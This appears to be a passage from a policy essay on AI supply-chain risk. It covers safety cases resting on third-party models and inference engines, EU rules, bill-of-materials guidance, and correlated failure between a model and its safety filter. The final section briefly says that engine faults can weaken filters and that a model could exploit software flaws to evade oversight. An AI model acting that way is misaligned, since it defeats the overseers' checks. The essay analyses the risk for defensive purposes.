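*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows a clearer approach with an invented company, RobotCorp, that deploys a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp's safety case lists what it relies on but does not assure, including the base agent as Google supplies it. Listing these dependencies is honest, but it can leave nobody responsible for some components. If Google's evidence covers the model it tested and RobotCorp's covers its own settings, neither covers an engine that Google replaces six months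 later. The two companies would have to agree on who repeats the tests.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) advises against pooling evidence without considering common-cause failure. If Google and RobotCorp both tested the agent with the same faulty scoring program, their agreement would add little support to the safety claim.

### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give certain information to companies that build on their models. That information includes, where applicable, how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the versions of relevant software. Open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they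 are powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

The act's voluntary code of practice calls for developers of systemic-risk models to state the conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold, and to update their report if something materially undermines that justification. A new inference engine would call for an update only if its effects were that large, and a developer would not know whether they were without testing for them.

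The act has separate rules, on a later timetable, for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. These rules call for written agreements between a system's provider and the suppliers of its components. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, which is reasonable for an unpaid maintainer like Lasse Collin. The exemption also means that a company using PyTorch or vLLM has to check those tools itself.

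The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also check third-party components and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. A product that used Babel in 2016 could have met that minimum without listing left-pad, because left-pad was several levels down.

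Official guidance on AI bills of materials goes further but is not binding. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for these lists to supplement the ordinary elements for software. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes the guidance as voluntary and says it could help companies meet some AI Act duties. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

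The US agency CISA said in 2023 that bills of materials should include AI models and their dependencies, including data (Institute for Security and Technology, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). CISA and partner agencies updated their general guidance on software bills of materials on July 31, 2026, according to NCSC New Zealand's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* explains that the new version replaces one from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI and online services.

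The bank can use a bill of materials to detect that its engine has changed since the last safety test, but only if it saved the bill of materials from the day of the test. Storing that copy with the test results would take very little effort.

### Whether these are ordinary security problems

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think the problem belongs to the security team. Past attacks mostly stole passwords and keys, and none is known to have made a popular model dangerous by altering its weights. Fixing a bad package may take only hours, while nobody has a reliable fix for a model that deceives its users. On this view, people who work on AI safety should spend their time on the model.

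The skeptic is probably right about most chatbots. If the worst likely outcome is a rude or mistaken answer, a company that pins its packages, installs fixes promptly and repeats a short test after each update has done most of what is worth doing.

The argument is weaker where a failure could be severe. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case looked for examples of severe harm without scheming and found two in ordinary software updates. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither incident involved a language model, but a shared inference engine can also deliver one mistake to many organizations at once.

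Misbehavior by the model and faults in its software also make each other worse. A filter matters most when the model would otherwise do something harmful, and an engine fault can weaken the filter at that moment. A model could exploit the same flaws as a human attacker to avoid oversight.

How much this matters depends mainly on β, which companies could start to measure. After each engine update, the bank could run the same harmful requests through its model and its filter separately and count how often both got worse. If both almost never got worse together over dozens of updates, the skeptic would have good evidence for leaving the matter to the security team. If they did so even occasionally, the bank would have to stop multiplying the two failure rates, and the cheapest improvement might be to run the filter on a different engine.
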